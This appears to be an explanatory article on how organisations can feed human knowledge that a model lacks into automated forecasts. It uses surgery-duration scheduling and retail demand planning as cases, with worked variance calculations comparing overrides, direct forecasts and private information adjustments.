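# Using human judgement in automated decisions when people know things the model does not but do not have the final say

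## Information and the right to decide

Suppose a hospital uses a statistical model to decide how long to reserve the operating room for each patient. For one patient, the model reserves two hours based on the type of operation, the patient's age and the surgeon's past times. The surgeon examined this patient yesterday and felt scar tissue from an earlier operation that nobody had entered in the record, so she expects to need longer. The hospital's rules do not allow her to change the booking. Her finding will affect the schedule only if the hospital has another way to include it in the calculation.

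Here the *decision right*, the authority to decide a case, lies with an automated system and its designers. Similar systems set stock orders, rank patients in a queue, and approve or refuse insurance cover. In each setting, someone close to the case may know something that the system's data leave out. Organisations have tried many ways to use that knowledge without handing the decision back to people. Some ask people for a number or a rating, while others infer people's judgement from records they keep for other reasons.

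Any such decision involves gathering facts about the case, combining them into a forecast, and deciding what to do. A traditional expert does all three, which makes it hard to tell which they do well. In the operating-room example, the surgeon gathers one of the facts, the model combines the facts into a forecast, and the hospital's booking rule determines what to do. Psychologists began to study these steps separately in the 1950s, and their results explain why organisations trust formulas and why they might still want to hear from the surgeon.

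### Experts against formulas

The psychologist Paul Meehl set the terms of the debate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He asked whether a trained professional or a statistical formula makes better predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will reoffend on parole. Recht explains in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (2025) that Meehl distinguished the kind of data from the method of combining it. The data could include interview notes or a clinician's impressions, as long as the formula received them too. Meehl also considered only problems with a few possible outcomes, and judged both the professional and the formula by their average success.

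Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the formula did as well as the professionals or better in all of about 20 early comparisons, once they had corrected the scoring of one study. They also summarise a later review of 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula did clearly better in 64, the professionals did clearly better in 8, and they were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference was one at least as large as 60% correct against 50%.

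In most of those 136 studies, the professionals had all the information the formula had and more. Grove and Meehl describe a 1943 study by Sarbin in which college counsellors predicted first-year students' grades. The equation used two variables, the student's high-school record and an aptitude test score. The counsellors had both, plus a personality inventory, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the equation did, and men's grades less well.

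The interviews may have held nothing useful about grades, or the counsellors may have learned something useful but lost it when they weighed it in their heads against everything else. Sarbin's comparison cannot show which, because the equation left out the counsellors' impressions.

Meehl gave the best-known illustration of this difficulty. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday the professor has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will lower the forecast to nearly zero, while the table still gives 90%. Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such exceptions, but he wanted the same kind of proof from them as from the table. He proposed counting how often clinicians are right when they say a case is different, and ignoring them if they still do worse than the table.

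Recht's mathematical restatement helps explain the effect of the broken leg. Suppose everyone with the same recorded data is in one group, and q is the share of the group for whom the event happens. A rule that uses only the recorded data must give the whole group the same forecast. If forecasts are scored by the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, the best possible forecast is q, and further thought about the same data cannot improve it. A fact like the broken leg splits the group into parts with different rates. Once someone records that fact, a formula can use it like any other. Meehl's result is about who should combine the facts, so it does not settle who should supply them.

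Jack Sawyer, another psychologist, took up that open question in a 1966 review. According to Pederson's *A Test of Sawyer's Model for the Comparison of Predictive Methods* (1974), Sawyer thought researchers had paid too much attention to the clinician as a combiner of data and too little to the clinician as a measuring instrument. He sorted 45 studies by where the facts came from as well as how they were combined, which gave six types of prediction.

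| Source of the facts | A person combines them | A formula combines them |
|---|---|---|
| A person's interviews or observations | Pure clinical | Trait ratings |
| Tests and records | Profile interpretation | Pure statistical |
| Both | Clinical composite | Mechanical composite |

Formulas combined facts as well as people did or better, whatever the source of the facts. People who had both kinds of facts predicted less well than people who had only tests and records, although Sawyer was comparing separate studies with different subjects. In Pederson's reading, the review neither proves nor rules out that clinicians contribute facts that tests miss.

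Stronger support comes from a 1972 study by Hillel Einhorn, which Dawes described in his 1979 paper *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*. Expert doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer of the lymphatic system. They scored features of each biopsy and then rated its overall severity. All the patients died, and the overall ratings had almost no correlation with how long they survived. The same doctors' feature scores did predict survival once Einhorn put them into a regression, a formula whose weights come from the outcomes of past cases. The comparison somewhat favors the regression, since the doctors had rated severity and not survival time. Still, the formula used only information the doctors had recorded.

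One problem with combining facts by judgement is that people are inconsistent. When pathologists rated the same biopsy twice, their two ratings correlated only moderately (0.63), according to *Principles for the Application of Human Intelligence*, a satirical essay in Behavioral Scientist about replacing algorithms with people.

The psychologist Robert Holt objected to the whole comparison between judgement and formulas. In Pederson's account, he argued that judgement enters at every stage, including the choice of what to measure and what counts as success, and that some formulas in Sawyer's survey had never been tested on a fresh sample. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, a 2013 paper by Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, dealt with the complaint about fresh samples by adjusting the formulas' results. It pooled 25 samples of employees and students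 and found that formulas improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50% over expert judgement. It also cites research in which experts who had the same cues as a formula typically added little or no insight beyond it. An expert's opinion of the test scores is therefore probably of little use to a system that already has them, but this conclusion does not extend to facts that the scores do not contain.

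### Public and residual information

*Public information* is the data the model uses, whether or not the person also sees them. A blood test in the model's data is public even if the doctor has never seen the result, but a limp that everyone on the ward can see is not public if it is missing from those data. *Residual information* is what a person knows that still helps to predict the outcome after accounting for everything the model uses. Many papers call it private information, which can mislead because a fact that only the person knows does not improve the prediction if it can already be inferred from the model's data.

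In symbols, Y = f(X, R) + noise, where Y is the outcome, such as the length of an operation, X is the public information and R is the residual information. The function f is the process that links X and R to Y, and the noise is the part of Y that nobody can foresee. A model that has only X can at best forecast the average of Y among cases with the same X. Its remaining errors come from the noise and from differences in R, and a person can help only with the errors from R.

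Someone less accurate than the model can still improve its forecasts if they have information it lacks. A surgeon who misremembers how long her operations usually take will forecast badly overall, but she may be the only one who felt a patient's scar tissue. A colleague who forecasts almost as well as the model, but has only the record it uses, adds nothing if the model already makes full use of that record.

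### What a signal is worth

A simple example shows how much a person's knowledge can add. Suppose the model's errors are normally distributed around zero with variance (average squared error) P. The surgeon's estimate of the operation's length has its own error, which has variance v and is independent of everything else. If the hospital moves the model's forecast a fraction w of the way towards her estimate, the remaining variance is (1 − w)²P + w²v. This is smallest when w = P/(P+v), and her estimate then reduces the variance by P²/(P+v).

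| Model's variance P | Person's variance v | Best weight on the person | Variance removed | Variance left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 0.8 | 320 | 80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 400 | 0.2 | 20 | 80 |

If the unit is minutes, a variance of 400 means a typical error of 20 minutes. Adding the estimate of a surgeon whose own variance is 100 reduces the typical error to about 9 minutes. If the hospital then installs a better model that cuts P from 400 to 100, the surgeon is as good as before, but her estimate reduces the variance by 50 instead of 320.

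The surgeon with a variance of 400 is a much worse forecaster than the better model, but giving her estimate a weight of 0.2 still reduces that model's variance by a fifth, from 100 to 80. If she could replace the forecast with her own, her estimate would in effect get a weight of 1, and the variance would instead rise to 400, making the schedule worse.

Better models can therefore reduce the value of human input even when people know as much as they did before. The size of the reduction depends on which errors the models remove. The example assumes that the surgeon's estimate bears on all of the model's error. If she knows only about scar tissue, and the new model better accounts for something unrelated, such as the speed of different operating teams, her knowledge removes as much variance as before. The value of human input can also rise again. Recht points out that statistical rules quickly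 lose accuracy as populations change. P then grows, and the weight that designers gave human input when the model was new becomes too low.

Financial markets provide some evidence of this effect. In *The opposing informational effects of AI trading*, Shimao (2026) models investors who each hold a private clue, such as news of a supplier's strong orders, and use AI to analyse public records. When the AI extracts more from the records, the clue changes the forecast less and investors trade on it less. Shimao found a related pattern in US earnings data covering 58,807 quarterly observations of companies. Adding current market information, such as the share price, cut the squared error of a simple forecasting model by 0.60% and that of a richer model by 0.14%.

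In 50 cases, Shimao also gave two language models the same hypothetical private estimate of a company's next earnings. When the models were also given past share returns, the estimate moved the forecasts of the newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, about 6% less than those of GPT-5.2. The test measured only how far the forecasts moved, so it does not show whether the smaller response was right.

### From free override to no human input

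An *override* is a person's replacement of the system's output with their own decision. Organisations can allow it freely, forbid it, or choose something in between. Roughly in order of how much authority people keep, the main arrangements are:

- free override, where the person may replace any output
- restricted override, where the person may change the output only in some cases, or only in one direction
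- *selective automation*, where the system decides some cases alone and sends the others to a person
- appeal, where the system decides first and people can contest the result
- requested input, where people supply a forecast, a fact or a rating and a formula determines how much it counts
- passive input, where the system uses traces of people's judgement in records they keep anyway
- full automation with no human input about the case.

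The ten cases below fall between the two extremes. In some of them, people keep part of the right to decide. For instance, when a system sends hard cases to a person, that person may well have the final say on them.

Companies now use several of these arrangements side by side. *Designing Decision Rights for AI*, a 2026 briefing from MIT CISR, a research centre at MIT's business school, draws on interviews with 27 executives at nine companies. It sorts decisions by ambiguity (how clearly the data determine the answer) and risk (how serious a wrong answer would be). It recommends automating decisions that are low in both. When ambiguity is low but risk is high, it recommends letting AI act within set limits while people monitor it and handle exceptions. It recommends more human involvement when ambiguity is high, with people leading and AI in support if risk is high too.

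The main example is One New Zealand, a telecommunications company that was running more than fifty AI agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) in early 2026. Agents resolve more than 60% of customer questions in the company's app. The company's leaders set limits, such as never giving a customer a wrong price, and a named manager is responsible for each agent's results. People there still control the rules but have given up much of their authority over individual cases.

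The company did not have a person answer every question because, according to its executives, this would slow the service without necessarily improving the outcome. MIT CISR gives no measured comparison of outcomes with and without a person. Other reasons for removing overrides are consistency, the long record of formulas combining facts better than experts, and evidence from surgery scheduling that people often override in the wrong cases. Removing overrides also has drawbacks. Recht warns that practitioners who defer too often to mechanical rules lose their expertise, and research on tennis umpires has examined what happens to their effort when a machine can overrule them.

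A case's ambiguity and risk do not show whether someone close to it knows something the model does not. A plan upgrade can look routine in the data while the employee who spoke to the customer last week knows that the customer is about to move abroad. If the company removes the employee's power to override the model, it prevents mistaken overrides but also loses this information, unless it asks the employee separately.

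## Surgery scheduling: asking doctors what the model does not know

Hospitals need to predict how long each operation will take. If one runs over, staff work late or the hospital cancels the day's last operation. If one finishes early, the room may stand empty until the next patient is ready. In most hospitals, surgeons have made these predictions, so researchers have years of their estimates to compare with statistical models.

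### What surgeons' estimates add

*Can statisticians beat surgeons at the planning of operations?* (Joustra, Meester and van Ophem, 2010) studied the Academic Medical Center, a 1,200-bed hospital in Amsterdam. About 36% of its daily operating programmes ran late, with average overtime of around 50 minutes, and 4% finished on time. In ophthalmology, the surgeon wrote an estimate of the operation's length on the patient's intake form, and planners added a fixed time for the anaesthetic. Between 2003 and 2008, 34% of eye operations finished more than 15 minutes later than planned and 18% finished more than 15 minutes early.

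Across the hospital, the estimates were too short by 17% on average, a bias that planners could correct by adding time to every case. The estimates were also imprecise, with an average gap of 36% between planned and actual time, in either direction. Eye surgeons underestimated by less than 3% on average in 2008, but their average gap was still nearly 29%, so adding time to every eye operation would have done little to reduce it. Part of the gap came from complications that nobody could foresee, and part may have come from surgeons judging similar cases differently on different days.

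Joustra and colleagues fitted several statistical models of surgery duration to eye, brain and gynaecological operations from 2003 to 2007, then tested them on operations from January to November 2008. The models used what the hospital knew when it planned each operation, including the surgeon's estimate. They often predicted duration better than the surgeons did, and the surgeon's estimate was one of their most important variables.

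The same paper describes a study by Eijkemans and others in which surgeons gave their estimates without seeing the historical average for the operation. The researchers put these estimates into a regression with the type of operation, the team's experience and facts about the patient. The regression explained about 80% of the variation in operating time. It cut overprediction by 19% and underprediction by 17%. The group of variables that included the surgeon's estimate contributed considerably, while patient characteristics such as age and body mass index contributed little.

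Ibrahim and Kim (2019), in *Is Expert Input Valuable?*, made the comparison more directly, with data from another hospital. They tested models that used only doctors' forecasts, only recorded data, or both. The combined models did best, so the doctors' forecasts contained information that the recorded data lacked. However, simple corrections to the doctors' forecasts did about as well. Those doctors had apparently accounted for much of the recorded data already, and a hospital without a good model could have gained most of the benefit by correcting their forecasts.

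Duke Health's *Algorithm Improves Accuracy of Scheduling Surgeries* reports that machine-learning models predicted how long surgeries would take 13% more accurately than human schedulers did, and that the hospital group has used its model on over 33,000 cases. The comparison is between models and schedulers forecasting separately, so it does not measure how much a surgeon's remark about a particular patient would improve the model's forecast.

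The Amsterdam surgeons kept much of the say over how much time to reserve for operations, deciding it with planners while the researchers tested their models on past cases. In 2008 the gynaecology and neurosurgery departments began to consult the average duration of the surgeon's last ten similar cases, but only as a guide. Planning inaccuracy was about 16% lower that year than in the previous five, though other changes could have contributed.

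Surgeons who control the schedule may also have reasons to give an estimate they do not believe. Joustra and colleagues point out that the estimates reflect surgeons' preferences as well as their experience, and that most surgeons seem to estimate low to avoid idle time in the operating room. A surgeon's estimate can therefore combine memories of similar operations, a wish for a full day's list and a finding from yesterday's examination, but a model with good records needs only the finding from the surgeon.

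### Asking for an adjustment

In *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021) assume that an algorithm makes the final forecast, using a person's answer as one of its inputs, and that the person cannot override it. The person is usually asked how long the operation will take, and answers with a *direct forecast*, their own full prediction. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong propose asking instead how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that the person has and the algorithm does not use. They call this answer a *private information adjustment*.

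Suppose the model forecasts 120 minutes for a patient, and the surgeon thinks the scar tissue she felt will add 25. If the hospital asks her to forecast the total time, she must also estimate how long the operation would take without scar tissue. Today she estimates 105 minutes, so she answers 130. On another day, after a run of slow operations, she might estimate 135 and answer 160. Her forecast would be 10 minutes above the model's on one day and 40 above it on the other, although her judgement about the scar tissue is the same. If the hospital had instead asked how many minutes to add to the model's forecast, she would have answered 25 on both days.

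The surgeon's adjustment is still only an input to the prediction algorithm. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) summarises the proposal as using this adjustment in place of the surgeon's direct forecast. The hospital can compare a surgeon's past adjustments with how long the operations actually took. If operations for which she asked for 20 extra minutes ran on average 16 minutes longer than the model forecast, the algorithm should give her adjustments a weight of 0.8. A request for 25 extra minutes would then add 20 minutes to the booking.

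Ibrahim and colleagues proved, in simplified mathematical models, that the adjustment makes predictions more accurate when people make random errors. Random error means that the same person gives different answers to the same facts, as the pathologists did when they rated a biopsy twice. The adjustment has no advantage for someone who is perfectly consistent. Its advantage grows with the random error people make in using public information and shrinks with the random error they make in using residual information.

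Their controlled experiments with students and with workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, supported these predictions. This is good evidence that the wording of the question matters, but the participants were not surgeons judging their own patients. The surgeons in the Amsterdam study gave direct forecasts, so that study cannot show how much a hospital would gain by changing the question.

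### Why the adjustment is more accurate

A simplified example with invented numbers shows where the advantage comes from. Suppose the operation takes m + R minutes, where m is the best forecast from the public information and R is the effect of the residual information. R averages zero and has a variance of 400. The example leaves out unforeseeable noise, which would add the same amount to every result below.

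The surgeon makes two errors. When she works out what the public information implies, she gets m + a, where a is a random error with variance 400. When she judges the effect of what only she knows, she gets R + b, where b is a random error with variance 100. The errors are unrelated to each other and to R. Her two possible answers are then:

- direct forecast: m + a + R + b
- private information adjustment: R + b.

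The algorithm already has m and can subtract it from the direct forecast, which leaves R + a + b. It cannot subtract a, because a is different every time. The direct forecast therefore measures R with an error variance of 400 + 100 = 500, while the adjustment measures it with an error variance of 100.

The best weight is again P/(P+v), where P = 400 and v is the error variance of the surgeon's measurement. The remaining variance is Pv/(P+v).

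| What the algorithm receives | Error variance of the surgeon's measurement | Best weight | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the surgeon | none | 0 | 400 |
| Direct forecast | 500 | 0.44 | 222 |
| Private information adjustment | 100 | 0.80 | 80 |

The typical error falls from 20 minutes to about 15 with the direct forecast and to about 9 with the adjustment. With a free override, it would rise to about 22 minutes (a mean squared error of 500). In every case, the same surgeon has the same knowledge of the patient.

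Changing the two errors shows how the advantage depends on them.

| Variance of public-information error (a) | Variance of residual-information error (b) | Mean squared error, direct forecast | Mean squared error, adjustment | Advantage of the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 100 | 222 | 80 | 142 |
| 100 | 100 | 133 | 80 | 53 |
| 0 | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| 400 | 400 | 267 | 200 | 67 |

When the surgeon uses the public information without error, a is always zero and the direct forecast is m + R + b. The algorithm subtracts m and is left with R + b, the same as the adjustment would have given it. When she is bad at judging the effect of scar tissue, as in the last row, b is larger in both answers, so removing the error a helps less.

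Even if she misjudges the public information, the advantage disappears as long as she makes the same mistake every time. If her forecasts for ordinary cases are always 15 minutes too low, the algorithm can learn this from past operations and add 15 minutes. If she always allows half as much extra time for older patients as she should, the algorithm can correct that too, because it has the patients' ages. Biased surgeons can therefore give useful direct forecasts if they are consistent. The Amsterdam eye surgeons had little bias but large errors, though it is unknown how much of their error was inconsistency.

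The example also assumes that the model makes the best possible use of its data, which real models may not. According to *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, people can improve a forecast by adjusting it, either because they know something important that the algorithm does not or because the algorithm is flawed. Suppose a model adds the usual times for two procedures, although the surgeon will prepare the patient only once. The surgeon sees that the total is too high, but both procedures are in the data, so she has no missing fact to report. Her direct forecast would correct the mistake, but her answer to the adjustment question, taken strictly, would be zero. A hospital that doubts its model could ask about such mistakes separately.

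### Counting the same information twice

People who combine forecasts without past results to guide them also risk giving too little weight to what only one forecaster knows. Suppose the model forecasts 120 minutes, and a surgeon who has read the same record but also knows about the scar tissue correctly forecasts 145. The average, 132.5, is too low because it gives full weight to the record, which influenced both forecasts, but only half weight to the scar tissue, which influenced only the surgeon's.

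Asking more surgeons does not necessarily improve the estimate. *Neutral Pivoting* (2024) describes how judges whose forecasts rest partly on the same information share a bias that stays the same size however large the panel is. Suppose an operation will take 150 minutes, but the record all the surgeons see suggests 120. Each surgeon also has a private clue, and these clues are right on average. If every surgeon gives the record and the clue equal weight, their answers will average about 135 minutes, whether the panel has five members or a hundred. Averaging cancels out the errors in the private clues but does not remove the error from the shared record.

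*Neutral Pivoting* considers forecasts made only once, with no history of how accurate the judges are. But a hospital that schedules thousands of operations can estimate from past cases how far to move its forecast from the record towards the surgeons' answers. Even so, a single surgeon's direct forecast includes her random error in reading the record. The adjustment avoids that error because she leaves the record out of her answer. The demand-planning case compares other ways of combining a person's forecast with a model's.

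### When people have the last word

A hospital could instead show the surgeon the model's forecast and let her change it. She knows when she has found something unusual, so in principle she could change the forecast for those patients and accept it for the rest. But in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) expected people to make their own prediction and take a weighted average of it and the algorithm's, using the same weight whether or not they had valuable information of their own. They call this *naive advice weighting*.

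An online experiment tested this idea by asking participants to predict demand for 20 products. Participants could see an algorithm's predictions and made the final prediction themselves. They did tend to give the algorithm's predictions a constant weight, so they followed the algorithm too closely when their own information was valuable and not closely enough when it was not. This raised prediction error by 20% to 61%.

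The surgery example shows how a constant weight causes both mistakes. Suppose the surgeon has residual information about only half of her patients, and knows which half. For those patients, the numbers are the same as before. For the others, R is zero and the model's forecast is as good as it can be, but her forecast still contains an error, with variance 400, from her reading of the public information. The table shows the mean squared error under four arrangements.

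| How the final forecast is made | Patients she has information about | Other patients | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Constant weight of 0.3 on her own forecast | 241 | 36 | 138.5 |
| Weight of 0.44 when she has information, otherwise 0 | 222 | 0 | 111 |
| Her adjustment, with a weight of 0.8 | 80 | 0 | 40 |

With the constant weight, she adjusts the forecast too little for the first group and needlessly for the second. Her average error is still lower than the model's, so a manager who looked only at the average might conclude that her overrides were working well. Her error would be even lower if she left the model's forecasts for the second group unchanged.

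Taking away her override does not by itself solve this problem. An algorithm that receives only her direct forecast, and gives it the same weight for every patient, makes the same errors as she does in the second row. Her forecast may differ from the model's because of scar tissue or because she read the record differently, and the algorithm cannot distinguish the two. If she gives an adjustment instead, she can answer zero, and the algorithm leaves the model's forecast unchanged. This is a second advantage of asking for the adjustment, besides the smaller error in each answer.

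Balakrishnan and colleagues then tried two ways of improving people's final predictions. In a second experiment, they told participants which variables the algorithm used, but not how it combined them. Participants became better at judging when and how to depart from the algorithm, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third experiment, the researchers tried to get participants to stop taking weighted averages and use only their private information to decide how far to depart from the algorithm. Prediction error fell by 34%.

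Much like a surgeon giving a private information adjustment, participants in the third experiment had to start from the algorithm's forecast and change it only for information the algorithm lacked. Unlike her, they had the final say. The result suggests that much of the benefit comes from separating the information the algorithm has from the information only the person has, and that a hospital could get part of that benefit while still letting the surgeon override the forecast. But if she has the final say, the hospital cannot use a formula based on past cases to decide how much weight her adjustments deserve and reduce those that are usually too large.

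### What doctors need to know about the model

To give a useful adjustment, a surgeon has to know what information the model already uses. If she does not know whether it uses the patient's weight, she may add time for obesity that the forecast already includes. The 25% reduction from naming the variables suggests that even a simple list helps, and a hospital can provide one even when nobody can easily explain the model's calculations. The list should leave out anything the hospital has on file but does not give the model, such as a scan report.

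A list of the model's variables is not always enough, because the forecast can partly reflect a fact that is not on the list, and few surgeons could work out by how much. Suppose scar tissue adds 25 minutes to an operation, and 80% of patients over 70 with a certain diagnosis have it. The model has no data on scar tissue, but it was trained on past operations in which these patients took longer, so its forecast for them already includes an extra 20 minutes (80% of 25). A surgeon who finds scar tissue in such a patient should ask for only 5 more minutes, and one who finds none should ask for 20 fewer.

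Surgeons may not have to allow for what the model has picked up indirectly. If they always ask for 25 extra minutes when they find scar tissue and none when they do not, their adjustments for this group of patients are 20 minutes too high in both cases. With enough past operations, the algorithm can learn to subtract the 20 minutes. This works only if surgeons answer consistently. If some allow for what the model has picked up and others do not, the algorithm needs enough cases from each surgeon to correct them separately.

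It is harder to decide whether surgeons should also see the model's forecast. A surgeon who sees 120 minutes may think the operation will take 140 and ask for an adjustment of 20, which is just her direct forecast minus the model's number. In the notation above, her answer is R + a + b, which includes her error in reading the record, so the advantage of asking for an adjustment is lost. She could avoid this by answering before she sees the forecast, or by naming the finding first and then saying how many minutes it adds. The surgeons in the study by Eijkemans and others gave their estimates without seeing the historical average, but they estimated the full operating time, not an adjustment. But a surgeon who sees the forecast may notice a mistake, such as a booking for the wrong procedure. The hospital would need another way for her to report that.

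A surgeon may also answer dishonestly. If she wants to fit another patient into the day, she can ask for too small an adjustment, just as she could give too low an estimate. The algorithm can correct for this if her answers are always too low by the same amount. But past cases are a poor guide to the right correction if she lowers her answers only on busy days, or starts to exaggerate once she notices that the algorithm is correcting them. One possible remedy is to pay people for accurate reports, as discussed in the case of the tennis umpires.

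The hospital also has to tell surgeons when it changes the model. Suppose it adds a field for scar tissue to the patient record and retrains the model, which now forecasts 145 minutes for the patient in the example instead of 120. If nobody tells the surgeon, she will still ask for 25 extra minutes. The algorithm, which still gives her adjustments a weight of 0.8, will add 20 of those minutes and book 165 for an operation that she and the model both forecast at 145.

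## Demand planning: six ways to combine a planner's judgement with a model

Manufacturers and shops forecast how much of each product customers will buy to decide how much to make and where to send it. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer where four people had to make more than 26,000 forecasts a week. Software therefore produces a first forecast for every product, and employees called demand planners change the ones they think are wrong.

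### What planners know

A typical model forecasts sales from past sales, prices and the time of year. A planner may also have heard that a large customer is about to switch supplier or a rival will launch a competing product next month. *Human judgment*, a chapter in a forecasting textbook, gives the example of salespeople who learn from conversations how a customer's business is doing, even though the customer has shared no figures.

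According to the textbook, companies can record a promotion's discount, length and advertising, and good models can use these data. The promotion is then public information. Planners often think that models miss the effect of promotions, but a planner who raises the forecast for a promotion the model already includes counts it twice. The planner can still help with something the record leaves out, such as a late delivery of the promotional displays.

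### One product, six methods

*Demand Planning for the Digital Supply Chain* (Brau, Aloysius and Siemsen, 2023) compares six ways of combining planners' knowledge with a model's forecast. A US patent application, *Collaborative Human-Machine Learning System* (2025), gives the equations and results in detail.

Suppose a model forecasts that a chain of shops will sell 1,000 bottles of a shampoo next week. The planner has learned that the shops will move the shampoo to a display at the end of the aisle, and she thinks this will sell 400 extra bottles. The model has no data on the move.

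With *judgmental adjustment*, she sees the model's forecast and changes it to 1,400. This is a free override and the most common method, used by 44.8% of respondents in an industry survey that Brau and colleagues cite.

With *statistical correction*, she makes her own full forecast and a formula removes her usual error. Suppose she forecasts 1,450 bottles, because she expects slightly higher ordinary sales than the model does. If her past forecasts were 60 too high on average, the corrected forecast is 1,390. The economist Henri Theil's fuller version fits the line demand = a₀ + a₁ × forecast to her past forecasts and the actual demand. It can also correct a planner whose high forecasts are too high and whose low forecasts are too low.

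*Forecast combination* averages the model's 1,000 and her 1,450 to get 1,225. As in the scar-tissue example, this gives only half weight to what she alone knows.

With *judgement as a model input*, the company asks the planner only how many extra bottles it will sell because of the special event, and does not show her the model's forecast. She answers 400, and the system adds all 400 to the forecast. Her answer is a private information adjustment, as in the surgery case, with a fixed weight of 1.

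In *integrative judgement learning*, she answers the same question, but a regression uses past cases to estimate how much weight her answer gets, as the hospital's algorithm did with surgeons' adjustments. If M is the model's forecast and A is her answer, the final forecast is α₀ + α₁M + α₂A. The regression updates the three α values after each period. If α₀ is 0, α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 0.75, her answer of 400 bottles raises the forecast by 300.

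In *human-guided learning*, a method introduced by Brau and colleagues, the planner reports only whether a special event will happen. The final forecast is α₀ + α₁M + α₂E, where M is the model's forecast and E is 1 if she reports an event and 0 if she does not. If similar displays have sold 280 extra bottles on average, α₂ is 280 and the forecast rises to 1,280, even though she estimated 400 extra bottles.

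| Method | Who sets the final number | Past data needed to combine the two | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental adjustment | The planner | None | 1,400 |
| Statistical correction | A formula | The planner's forecasts and actual sales | 1,390 |
| Forecast combination | A fixed formula | None | 1,225 |
| Judgement as a model input | A fixed formula that adds the planner's amount in full | None | 1,400 |
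| Integrative judgement learning | A formula that learns | Model forecasts, the planner's amounts and actual sales | 1,300 |
| Human-guided learning | A formula that learns | Model forecasts, reports of similar events and actual sales | 1,280 |

Brau and colleagues expected human-guided learning to do best because planners are good at noticing events but less good at judging their effect on sales. People tend to think about how large an effect could be and neglect how likely it is. A 10% chance of an extra order for 100 bottles should raise the forecast by only 10, but a planner excited by the order may add 50.

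But a yes-or-no report leaves out the size of the event. If the planner reports that a customer is leaving, human-guided learning lowers the forecast by the same amount whether that customer buys 50 bottles a week or 500, unless the company has separate categories for large and small customers. Human-guided learning also cannot estimate the effect of an event that has never happened before. Integrative judgement learning can still use the planner's estimate in that case, with a weight learned from her estimates for other events.

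### Laboratory and field results

The first experiment had 353 participants, most or all of them students at an American university. Each forecast demand for 30 periods. Demand rose steadily with little noise, but in some periods a special event added 35 to 47 units. The model's forecasts included the exact trend but not the events. Participants got a warning before each event and saw how large its effect might be. Of the six methods, only judgmental adjustment let them set the final forecast.

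A second experiment with 95 students used much noisier demand and larger events. All the students used judgmental adjustment, and the researchers then calculated what the two learning methods would have forecast from the same changes.

The field study used 3.97 million weekly forecasts made at a large retailer between February and September 2020. The retailer had just introduced a machine-learning system, and its planners could change any forecast if they gave a reason, such as a discount or a new store nearby. The planners made the final decision throughout. The researchers calculated the two learning methods' forecasts afterwards, training the methods on the first ten weeks of data.

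The table gives the average error in each study, divided by the error of a simple forecast that repeats the previous period's sales. Lower numbers are better. The results for both experiments cover only periods with a special event.

| Method | First experiment | Second experiment | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | not reported | not reported | 1.02 |
| Judgmental adjustment | 0.38 | 0.89 | 1.04 |
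| Statistical correction | 0.56 | not tested | not tested |
| Forecast combination | 0.43 | not tested | not tested |
| Judgement as a model input | 0.49 | not tested | not tested |
| Integrative judgement learning | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.96 |
| Human-guided learning | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.96 |

In the first experiment, asking people for an amount and adding it in full produced a larger error (0.49) than letting them change the forecast themselves (0.38). The error fell to 0.31 when a formula learned how much weight to give the amount. Asking people only for what the model lacks was therefore not enough by itself. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, found something similar with real Walmart sales data. Participants who could adjust the trend, the seasonal patterns and the effect of events separately made the most harmful changes of any group.

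The experiments give little evidence of how well people spot events, because participants were warned of each one. Human-guided learning may have done worse in the second experiment because the researchers' calculation treated any change to the forecast as a report of an event, so a small tweak in an ordinary period counted the same as a large change before an event. Integrative judgement learning used the size of the change, which helps to tell the two apart.

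At the retailer, the planners' changes made the model's forecasts slightly worse, but the same changes improved the forecasts when a regression set their weight. Human-guided learning did better than integrative judgement learning for the two most common reasons for a change, discounts and *phantom inventory* (stock that appears in the records but is not in the shop). Planners had made 190,935 changes for discounts and 72,000 for phantom inventory, so there were many examples to fit the formula to.

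Some of the improvement at the retailer may not have come from the planners, because the regressions also estimated α₀ and α₁, which can correct a model that is regularly too high or too low. Brau and colleagues did not report a regression with the model's forecast alone, so it is unclear how much the planners' knowledge added. *Human judgment* warns that planners might also try to outsmart a formula if they know it is correcting them.

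### How much weight the planner's forecast deserves

A company with enough past data can calculate the best weights for the planner's forecast and the model's, rather than giving each half the weight. The calculation has to allow for errors that the two forecasts share. For example, both may miss a fall in demand because both are based on last month's sales.

Let σm and σp be the standard deviations of the model's and the planner's errors (their typical sizes), and let ρ be the correlation between the errors. Suppose neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If the model gets weight w and the planner gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined error is

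w²σm² + (1 − w)²σp² + 2w(1 − w)ρσmσp.

The weight on the model that makes this as small as possible is

w = (σp² − ρσmσp) / (σm² + σp² − 2ρσmσp).

When the errors are unrelated, ρ is zero and the formula gives the same weights as the one for the surgeon's estimate. The next table uses a typical error of 100 bottles for the model alone (σm) and 150 for the planner alone (σp).

| Correlation of errors | Best weight on the model | Best weight on the planner | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, half and half |
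|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.31 | 83 | 90 |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 98 | 109 |
| 0.8 | 1.24 | −0.24 | 98 | 119 |

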